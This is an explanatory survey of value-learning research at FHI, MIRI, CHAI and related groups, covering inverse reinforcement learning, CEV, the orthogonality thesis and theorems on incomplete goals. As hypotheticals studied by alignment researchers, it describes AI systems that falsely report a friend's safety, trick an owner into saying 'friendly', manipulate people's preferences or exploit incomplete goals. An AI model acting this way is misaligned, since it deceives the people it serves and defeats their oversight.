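# Value learning as a research problem at the Future of Humanity Institute and other existential-risk groups

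## The value-learning problem and the groups that worked on it

Value learning means having an AI system infer from evidence what people value and act on those inferences, instead of following goals its programmers wrote by hand. From about 2015 to the early 2020s, it was a main line of technical work at several groups that study existential risks, the ways humanity could go extinct or lose its long-term potential. The best known were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

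*The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI technical report (Soares, 2015), gives the usual illustration of the problem. The makers of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, ask it to cure cancer. They define the goal as finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human, which is already hard to specify. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people as test subjects, though the makers want none of these. Greater capability makes the problem worse, because people would build such a system to find plans that nobody has thought of, and some of those plans will damage things that nobody thought to mention.

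Soares concluded that even a simple task requires a system that has learned in detail what people value and don't value. He added that the system must be motivated to act on that knowledge, because a machine could work out exactly what its makers meant and still have no reason to do it. He and others also held that nobody could write that detail in by hand. He compared the problem to recognising cats in video, where programmers can't write a formal rule that picks out cats but can build a system that learns to do so from examples. Value learning applies the same indirect approach to goals.

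### States, rewards and choices

Most of this research uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a simple example, a kitchen robot watches a woman, Ana, make herself one hot drink each morning. A *state* is a description of how things are, such as Ana's cup being empty, holding tea or holding coffee. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as making tea. A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how good it is, and a *utility function* does the same for whole outcomes. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "make tea whenever the cup is empty".

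Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the learner observes someone's behaviour, assumes that the person is pursuing a reward function, and tries to infer that function. Soares traced the technique to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Russell later founded CHAI.

The robot needs some candidate reward functions and an assumption about how rewards lead to choices before it can infer anything from what Ana drinks each morning. Suppose it has two candidates. In the first, tea is worth 1 to Ana and coffee is worth 0, and in the second, the values are reversed. If the robot assumes that Ana always picks the better drink, one cup of tea rules out the second candidate. But if she makes coffee the next day, neither candidate fits both choices, and the inference fails.

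For this reason researchers commonly assume that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with random errors. The rule is

P(action) ∝ exp(α × value of the action)

where the value of an action is the total reward the person can expect to follow from it. In Ana's case that is just the worth of the drink. The number α stands for how reliable she is. At α = 0 she picks at random and her choices carry no information, and as α grows she comes closer to never making a mistake. With α = 2, someone who prefers tea makes tea with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%, and makes coffee the other 12% of the time.

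The robot can now learn by *Bayesian updating*. It multiplies the probability it gave each candidate beforehand by the probability of Ana's choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If it starts at 50% for each, one cup of tea raises "Ana prefers tea" to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. If she makes coffee on the third morning, the probability falls back to 88%.

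Soares thought the IRL methods of his time missed part of what people care about, because they recorded preferences only over what a person observes and not over how things actually are. He gave the example of an AI system whose operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report would see a slightly better world in the second case, but most people would still be appalled by it.

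### Dewey's definition of a value learner

IRL provides evidence about values but does not specify what a machine should do while that evidence is incomplete. Later writers built on the definition of value learning in *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), which argues against reinforcement learning as a design for extremely capable agents. A reinforcement learning agent aims to maximise its expected reward, and since people have other goals, Dewey expected it often to act against those goals. He proposed instead "value learners", which can learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the start, provided their designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

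In the passage that LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, quotes in its entry on value learning, the designers supply a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. They also supply a probability for each, which depends on the agent's *interaction history*, the full record of what it has done and perceived. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

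Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a history of all the agent's interactions, from its first moment to its last. The first factor is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a* now. The second is the probability that a candidate utility function U is the right one, given that history, and the third is the history's score under U. The agent multiplies the three factors and adds up the products over every candidate and every possible future. No real machine could compute this sum, but the rule is a standard that a practical design might approximate.

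For example, suppose Ana's robot follows this rule, has seen her make tea once, and must now make her a drink. Making tea has an expected value of 0.88 and making coffee 0.12. Asking her first would annoy her a little, which subtracts 0.05, but the robot would then make the right drink, which is worth 1. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.95, so the robot asks. After she has made tea twice, the robot is 0.98 confident that she wants tea. This is higher than the 0.95 from asking, so it makes tea without asking. This behaviour follows from the robot's uncertainty and how much a question annoys Ana, without a separate rule about when to ask.

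It also depends on the assumed value of α. A robot that assumed Ana was more reliable, with α = 5, would be 99% sure after a single cup and would never ask. If Ana is actually rather careless about her drinks, that robot is overconfident, and the rule includes no check for this error.

*Value learners & wireheading* gives another small example, a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who may be at work or at home. The correct utility function depends on where the customer is, so learning values partly means learning ordinary facts. When the drone learns the customer's location, it should update and fly there.

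In this formula, the probability of each U depends on the whole future history, which the agent's own actions partly determine. An agent that already has some leanings might therefore act to produce evidence that favours utility functions it can easily satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out the conditions under which some kinds of agent face this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

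The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, explained the idea with a thought experiment. Someone writes down a set of values and seals the paper in an envelope. An agent of roughly human intelligence is then given one final goal, to realise as fully as it can whatever values the paper describes. The agent has not read the paper, but it can infer from people's other writing and their behaviour that the values are more likely to include reducing injustice and suffering than covering every lake with plastic bags. It has a strong reason to find out more, because it can serve almost any set of values better once it knows what they are. It also has a reason to be careful, because the paper may well mention human welfare, and wiping out humanity to free up resources could then destroy what the agent is meant to promote. The agent's goal stays the same as its beliefs about the goal change.

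That last feature separates a value learner from a reinforcement learner that gets feedback from people. *Superintelligence 21*, a post written for a reading group on Bostrom's work, gives the example of an owner who keeps telling an AI that certain actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to value hearing the word as often as possible, and would be willing to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable.

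One reader objected in the post's comments that a machine trained on such labels cannot distinguish the label "friendly" from actual friendliness. Forcing the owner to say "friendly" would then fit the training data just as well as being friendly. The reply was that the problem goes away if the machine treats an action's friendliness as the cause of the owner's words, rather than the reverse. The reply is right for an agent that follows Dewey's rule and already has the correct P(U | h), but the objection still applies to training, because the rule does not specify how training could produce such an agent.

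The envelope also illustrates a related difficulty. The goal has to refer to the paper as it was when someone sealed it, because otherwise the agent could do very well by replacing the description with one that is easier to satisfy. In reality there is no paper, and what people value is spread across their brains, their behaviour and what they say. Somebody has to decide how each of these counts as evidence. Dewey left that decision to the designers, and most of the research that followed dealt with it.

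### The groups

Bostrom set up FHI in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin, initially for three years. Much of its early work dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. FHI turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, as technical researchers on AI safety. Many AI practitioners doubted that the subject had any scientific content, and FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences.

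Owain Evans joined FHI in 2015, directly after a doctorate in philosophy at MIT. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from advanced technology, gave its first round of AI grants. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million. Evans received one of the grants, $227,212 for a project on inferring human values. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he ran the project with Andreas Stuhlmüller until 2018.

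*Inferring Human Values*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of the project, describes a weakness in existing algorithms, which assume that people plan and act optimally. People choose worse routes than Google Maps does because they can't compare as many paths, and they also procrastinate and act on impulse. The noisily rational rule allows only for random mistakes, and a habit of procrastinating is not random. Evans planned to build algorithms that could learn preferences from people with such habits, and to check the results against what those people said they wanted. He also meant to study whether the approach could ever capture all human values. The grant supported Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), who presented *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* at AAAI, one of the main academic conferences on AI.

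Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the older of the two groups, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its researchers worked mostly on theory, asking what goals a superintelligent system would need for things to go well. MIRI and FHI had been in contact since at least 2008, when Yudkowsky spoke at an FHI conference on global catastrophic risks. Soares's report is typical of MIRI's work in that it contains no experiments and lists many open problems.

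CHAI was closer to mainstream computer science. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote address at a conference FHI hosted in 2013 and founded CHAI in 2016. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge the same year and gave the Oxford and Berkeley researchers a joint programme. The Centre says teams from FHI and CHAI led its Value Alignment Project, which aimed to prevent AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values. The Oxford side worked on "interruptible" agents, which do not resist being shut down, and "active" agents, which incur a penalty for observing their rewards. Evans published a workshop paper on active agents in 2016 with David Krueger, Jan Leike and John Salvatier.

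The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, approached value learning through ethics and risk analysis. Baum wrote about choices that come before any learning, such as whose values a system should count and how it should combine them.

By the end of the decade, some people at FHI had moved towards other methods. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback after leaving FHI. In that method, a model that has learned to predict human approval (a *reward model*) is used to train another system. The method became a standard part of how companies build large language models. In 2019 Evans took a second post at Ought, a San Francisco organisation, where he studied how to break hard questions into pieces that people can judge.

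FHI had grown to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from hiring or raising money, and late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, though he concedes that his history is not unbiased. Ough, a journalist, heard the same complaint from former staff, but he also found people who thought the institute had caused some of its own trouble. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that being uncooperative had constantly done it serious harm. The university gave Ough only the general statement it had already released, so its own account of the reasons is missing.

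### Five approaches

These groups agreed that a machine should learn values from evidence, but disagreed about what the evidence could show and how much a machine needed to learn. Their work falls roughly into five approaches.

- **Extrapolating from what people want now.** Yudkowsky, and later Soares and Bostrom, considered systems that would work out what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, and then act on that.
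- **Modelling human error.** Evans and his co-authors kept to inference from behaviour, but gave the learner an account of people's false beliefs and inconsistencies so that it would not mistake a lapse for a preference.
- **Supplying normative assumptions.** Armstrong came to argue that no amount of behaviour can show which acts are lapses, and that designers must add explicit assumptions about what counts as a person's real preference.
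- **Assistance games.** Russell's group at CHAI studied games in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows, which gives the machine a reason to watch, ask and defer.
- **Learning tasks and judgments.** Paul Christiano and others set aside *ambitious* value learning, which seeks values full enough to judge situations nobody has faced, for *narrower* targets, such as an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length.

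## Why these groups held that values must be learned

The five approaches share an argument for learning values. Intelligence alone won't give a system good goals, so its makers have to supply them. If they write a goal that omits something people care about, a system that pursues the goal hard enough will sacrifice that thing. People care about so many things that any goal short enough to write by hand will omit some of them. Hand-written goals will therefore fail, and a system has to learn the missing detail from people.

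### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued against relying on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself that kidnapping test subjects is wrong. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is as useful for making paperclips as for curing disease.

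Some philosophers believe in objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom replied that even if they are right, an agent could plan extremely well and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts. He used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very cleverly to move all his suffering to Tuesdays.

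In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrow version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Anyone who denies the narrower claim for some goal G has to accept the odd conclusions that a human society could not build an effective agent with goal G, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to succeed, and that such a society could not pursue G effectively itself.

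The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, not a prediction of which ones people will build. Armstrong noted that real designers would aim at a narrow range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. If good goals were easy to write down, designers could heed the warning with little effort.

### What happens to the things a goal omits

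In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple recogniser to identify positive emotions from people's faces, voices and body language. A much more intelligent system would then act to produce as many of those emotions as possible, as judged by the recogniser. Soares expected such a system to manufacture huge numbers of robots that imitate happy people, because they would trigger the recogniser using fewer resources than real people. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

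To explain the failure, Soares imagined plotting outcomes on three axes: the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size, and how much they matter morally. Almost everything in human experience falls in one small region of this space, where the things that look happy are people of ordinary size who matter morally. Within that region, a higher count is usually better, but the highest counts lie far outside it, where the objects are tiny and have little moral worth. Hibbard's goal depends only on the count, so it doesn't constrain size or moral worth. Soares quoted Russell's general point that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values.

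A more sophisticated goal can fail in the same way. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that a system would become curious and creative if it sought out data that it could not yet predict but could quickly learn to compress. Scientists do something similar when they find a law that sums up thousands of observations. Soares pointed out that the system could score well much more easily by building devices that encrypt long streams of very regular data. It could observe the streams while they still looked random, and then reveal the key. All the data would become compressible at once, and the system could repeat this forever without discovering anything.

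Designers might respond by forbidding bad plans one at a time. To stop Hibbard's system from building robots, they could require that the emotions come from real humans. The system might then drug people, and if the designers ruled out drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each new rule blocks one way to get a high count, but the system still seeks the highest count it can get, so it turns to the nearest plan that is still allowed. The rules work only if the designers think of every bad plan before the system, which is much better at searching, finds one they missed.

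Soares also gave a real example, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs through repeated variation and selection, had to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation containing only the features that people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator. The incident was harmless and can't show how often such surprises would be disastrous, but it shows that even a simple search can use parts of the world its designers never considered.

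### A worked example and a theorem

Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water a day between a village's fields, which get *x*, and its drinking supply, which gets *y*. The true value to the village is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit for a use does less good than the one before, and running out of water for either use is unboundedly bad. The best split is 50 units each, where an extra unit does equal good in both uses (1/*x* = 1/*y*). But the designers think only of the harvest and write the goal as ln *x*.

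| Fields (*x*) | Drinking (*y*) | Written goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

If the fields start with 10 units, the machine's first changes help the village, and designers who watched only those changes would think the goal was working. Once the fields get more than the drinking supply, the written goal keeps rising while the true value falls. Increasing the fields' share from 99 units to 99.99 raises the written goal by about 0.01 and lowers the true value by about 4.6. As the drinking supply approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

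Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, at CHAI, proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has L attributes and a person always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent the attributes from all increasing forever. The person gives a machine a goal that refers to only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The machine keeps improving its score until it approaches the maximum, or without end if there is no maximum.

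Their main theorem concerns any level of true value *u*, however low. It says that pursuing the incomplete goal will eventually bring the true value down to *u* or below if two conditions hold:

- For every level of value, the set of achievable states worth at least that much is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
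- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall low enough. How low depends on *u*.

When both hold, the choice of attributes the person included and the method the machine uses make no difference. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could construct an incomplete goal that a machine can pursue to the limit while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

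The village example shows why the conditions matter, although it fits the model only loosely because logarithms are undefined at zero. If a law reserves 20 units for drinking, the machine stops at 80 and 20, where the true value is 7.38. That is worse than the best split but better than the 6.80 the village started with, so pursuing the incomplete goal has helped somewhat. If instead a unit of water is always worth the same in either use, the true value is *x* + *y*. The compactness condition then fails, and every division of the 100 units is equally good.

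The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that it holds if value and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, provided that the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows and the resources needed for each further unit of the attribute stay above some fixed minimum. They illustrated the theorem with an imaginary recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the goal included, the true value eventually fell below its starting point.

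The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so a designer can't use it to work out how much optimisation is safe. It also doesn't show that learning a full set of values is the only remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a machine can do good with an incomplete goal if it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, though they admitted that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. In another version of the model, a person replaces the goal at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most. If the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react, this guarantees improvement until those attributes no longer matter more than the rest. This remedy is itself a kind of value learning, because the machine keeps receiving new information about what the person wants. Soares also thought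 that building systems that optimise less hard was promising, but he left that idea to others.

### How much there is to write down

The theorem would not be a problem for a designer who could list everything people care about. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why nobody is likely to be able to write such a list. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

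Arbital argues against shortening the list by treating some items as means to others. For example, a weak system that maximised happiness might also protect freedom, because more freedom often makes people happier and a little more of it could be the best the system can offer. A powerful system would have better options, such as keeping a large number of brains in a state of maximum happiness, which would not require any freedom.

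Arbital contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes. Because those tasks drew on the same core, people could later work out general relativity. If values have no such core, good behaviour on one set of moral problems is weak evidence of good behaviour on an unfamiliar one.

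Yudkowsky also argued in *Value is Fragile*, an essay for the blog Overcoming Bias, that losing just one part of human values could destroy nearly all the worth of the future. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings but didn't care whether they were true might feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends when it had done neither. He also imagined a system that made real discoveries but had no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

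Yudkowsky argued that boredom's usefulness does not mean every successful mind would have it, because an efficient agent explores only as much as it expects to be worthwhile and then repeats the best option it has found. He considered the human desire for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post that accepts his view of human values, cautions that agents with complex values might still choose a simple future.

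Much of this case rests on thought experiments. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* adds evidence from psychology to similar examples from moral philosophy, and concludes that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Arbital also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a short formula exists: fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. But that figure applies to strings chosen at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, which may have left plenty of regularities. Arbital accepts that a fairly short program might find human values by simulating evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. It rules the program out because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of sentient species. The defensible claim is therefore the practical one that people have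 no short formula they could find and safely use.

One commenter on the entry doubted that the degree of complexity matters much, because even if all humans were certain that they wanted only diamonds, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one precise specification of that goal. The reply was that complexity also affects modest tasks. If there were a simple way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones, people could safely use an AI system for limited jobs and postpone the question of humanity's long-term future. Without one, even a system asked to paint all the cars pink needs a goal that won't lead it to fill galaxies with pink cars.

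### Two problems with learning from examples

Since nobody can write down the goal, designers might train a system on descriptions of outcomes, each labeled by how good it is. Soares found two problems with this method that remain even if every label is correct.

One problem is that the labels may no longer refer to anything when the system's model of the world changes. Suppose programmers want a system to produce diamond. They think of the world as made of atoms, so they label each outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model. Later the system develops a better model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in this model, so every outcome appears to contain no diamond. Even if the system is 99.9% confident in its new physics, it will act entirely on the 0.1%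 chance that basic carbon atoms exist, because only then would its actions appear to differ in how much diamond they produce.

Soares used the term *ontology identification* for the task of finding what the labels refer to in the new model. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as real. Peter de Blanc had raised the problem in 2011. A person can see that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom, but nobody had a general method for a machine to do the same. Soares suggested that a system might reinterpret its training data whenever it improved its model, though he thought the idea needed new insights before anyone could state it formally. Ontology identification is harder for values than for diamonds, because "person" and "friend" have no definition in terms of particles that programmers could check.

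Soares called the other problem *unforeseen inductions*. He illustrated it with an old machine-learning parable about a program that learned to pick out photographs of woods that hid a tank. It did very well on photographs held back from training but badly on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to detect brightness.

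Examples of values could mislead a system in the same way. Suppose the designers give high ratings to real happy people and low ratings to real suffering. They probably won't think to include robots that imitate happiness. Their examples then fit the rule "human-shaped things that say they are happy are good" just as well as the intended one, and the system may build the same robots as Hibbard's. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because designers who overlook something in the training examples are likely to overlook it in the tests too.

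A safer system would notice what its examples leave open and ask about it, but examples leave almost everything open. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. He thought a system with a good model of human beings could work out which of these questions people care about, which was a reason to study learners that infer what people want from a model of the people themselves. Like an agent that shapes its own evidence, such a learner might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Designers can't simply forbid it to influence people, because every question it asks has some influence.

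### Does the argument need a maximiser?

The failures above all involve a system that pushes a single measure as high as it can. *Coherence arguments* give one reason to expect advanced AI to behave this way. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one she prefers. If she starts with tea, three swaps leave her with tea again and three pence poorer. Such arguments are meant to show that an agent should always act as if it were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Shah writes in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that if an agent breaks this rule, there is another strategy that never does worse than the agent's own and sometimes certainly does better.

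Rohin Shah, then a researcher at CHAI, objected to inferring from this result that AI would be *goal-directed*, meaning that it would consistently steer the world towards particular outcomes. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a creature that lies on the ground and twitches, one can write a utility function that gives 1 if the creature makes exactly the twitches it does make in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The creature is perfectly coherent by that function, though it has no plans and threatens nobody. Similarly, Ana may enjoy swapping drinks and think the three pence well spent. Coherence therefore does not prove that an AI system will be goal-directed, let alone dangerous.

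Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a system could logically be coherent without being goal-directed, but thought this objection missed the practical question of which systems are likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but the agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has. She described an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something close to what $5 would have bought. If the program prefers having money to wasting it, the program, its makers and its users all have some reason to fix the inconsistency. Grace expected such fixes to produce an agent that pursues roughly the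 same ends with less waste, rather than one that wants to twitch.

Shah is right that the theorems alone can't establish that advanced AI will have goals. Grace instead proposed a pressure toward consistency, but she did not claim to know how strong it is. People remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and a system without anything like preferences might not be subject to the pressure at all.

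The argument for learning values can hold however that dispute is settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires only a process that keeps raising its score on a fixed and incomplete goal, not a machine with coherent preferences. Bird and Layzell's algorithm found the radio without having any preferences. Designers create such a process whenever they train a system hard to increase a chosen measure. The argument is much weaker for systems that do bounded tasks and never optimise one measure across the whole world, which is how Eric Drexler, another FHI researcher, proposed to organise advanced AI.

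## Learning what people would want on reflection, and whose reflection counts

A system that learns values from people will learn their mistakes too. People hold false beliefs, act on impulses they later regret, and change their minds about what is right. If a powerful system learned what people want today and pursued it from then on, it would make today's errors permanent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. He suggested that later generations may be just as horrified by something that seems normal now, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school.

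Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's *volition*.

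Designers may be as mistaken about morality as anyone else, so building in the principles they think are right may not correct people's errors. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. Nobody outside al-Qaeda would advise them to build in the principles they felt surest of. Better advice would be to build a system that works out what everyone, including them, would want after learning more and reflecting. The programmers would give Yudkowsky the same advice, so he thought he should follow it.

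### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky called his proposal *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. The system would start with a model of each person's mind, as detailed as its predictions required. It would then predict how that person's wishes would change under four improvements:

1. The person learns relevant facts, as when Fred finds out where the diamond is.
2. The person thinks faster and for longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week.
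3. The person becomes more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, his volition does not include it.
4. People develop together, because company and argument shape what they value.

Finally, the system would compare everyone's extrapolated wishes and act where they agreed strongly enough.

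Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of someone's wishes. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would accept a short-distance wish as soon as they heard the explanation but would not understand a long-distance one.

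The scheme would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish shared by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one shared by 60%. It would also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky considered an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

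He intended CEV only as a first step. People's extrapolated wishes might favour a different system, perhaps one with a bill of rights, or no such system at all. This is why he wanted to combine everyone's wishes at the start instead of giving each person a separate system. A collective decision could still hand control to individuals, but separate systems would have no way to revise the rules for how they interact. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system acted and answer only yes or no.

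The essay describes a goal but no method for building a system that pursues it. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident they can align it with complicated targets. Few developers could meet that condition with their first powerful system.

### Bostrom's alternatives

Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Chapter 12 compares ways of giving a machine whatever goal its makers choose, including value learning, and chapter 13 asks which goal they should choose. He observed that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and designers who pick a theory will probably be wrong too. A superintelligence would be better able to answer the question. Under *indirect normativity*, designers specify how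 a system should find the right values and leave the system to find them. CEV is one example, and Bostrom discussed several others.

The most direct alternative is to tell the system to do whatever is morally right. Designers would not have to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the system would not carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes if these turned out to be monstrous. However, there may be no fact about what is morally right, and if there is one, acting on it could be terrible for people. If morality required only maximizing pleasure, for instance, the system might break down human bodies and use the matter to make something that feels more pleasure.

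Bostrom therefore considered a compromise, in which the system picks the morally permissible option that humanity's CEV would most prefer. People could then keep what they care about as long as keeping it was not wrong. But if only the morally best action is permissible, the compromise gives the same result as the first alternative. He also discussed telling the system to do what its makers mean. That still requires an account of what people mean when their wishes are confused or mistaken, which is the question CEV was supposed to answer.

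In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Dale and Saad (2024) describe a practical difficulty with moral goals. Many moral concepts are hard to define formally or measure, whereas social scientists have well-tested ways to measure preferences. Dale and Saad point out that this makes preferences easier to learn but doesn't show that preferences are the right target.

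### Does reflection lead anywhere in particular?

Different ways of informing someone may lead to different values. For example, a person who hears one argument first may judge the next one differently. Yudkowsky wanted people to reflect in company because he thought social life encourages kindness. Baum replied in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, while individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Designers would also have to decide how long the reflection lasts and what to do about any contradictions that remain. The same decisions arise for Armstrong's later proposal to synthesise one person's preferences and for Christiano's plan to predict the results of long deliberation.

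Baum also doubted that reflection reliably improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people hold that view before they study philosophy, so Baum thought Benatar's original values were probably better than his idealised ones. The example supports Baum's doubt only if Benatar is mistaken, and a defender of CEV could say that further reflection would reveal the mistake. Baum accepted that nobody knows whether such cases are common.

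Yudkowsky's answer was to start from improvements that are relatively easy to define. A designer can ask what Fred would mean by "wise" if he knew more and thought faster, then use Fred's definition in the next round. Asking what Fred would mean if he were wiser would require already having a standard of wisdom. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable results, and he was content with any result that made a good world to live in. But this relies on a judgment of what makes a world good, and if the starting points lead to different judgments, extrapolation alone cannot supply a neutral one.

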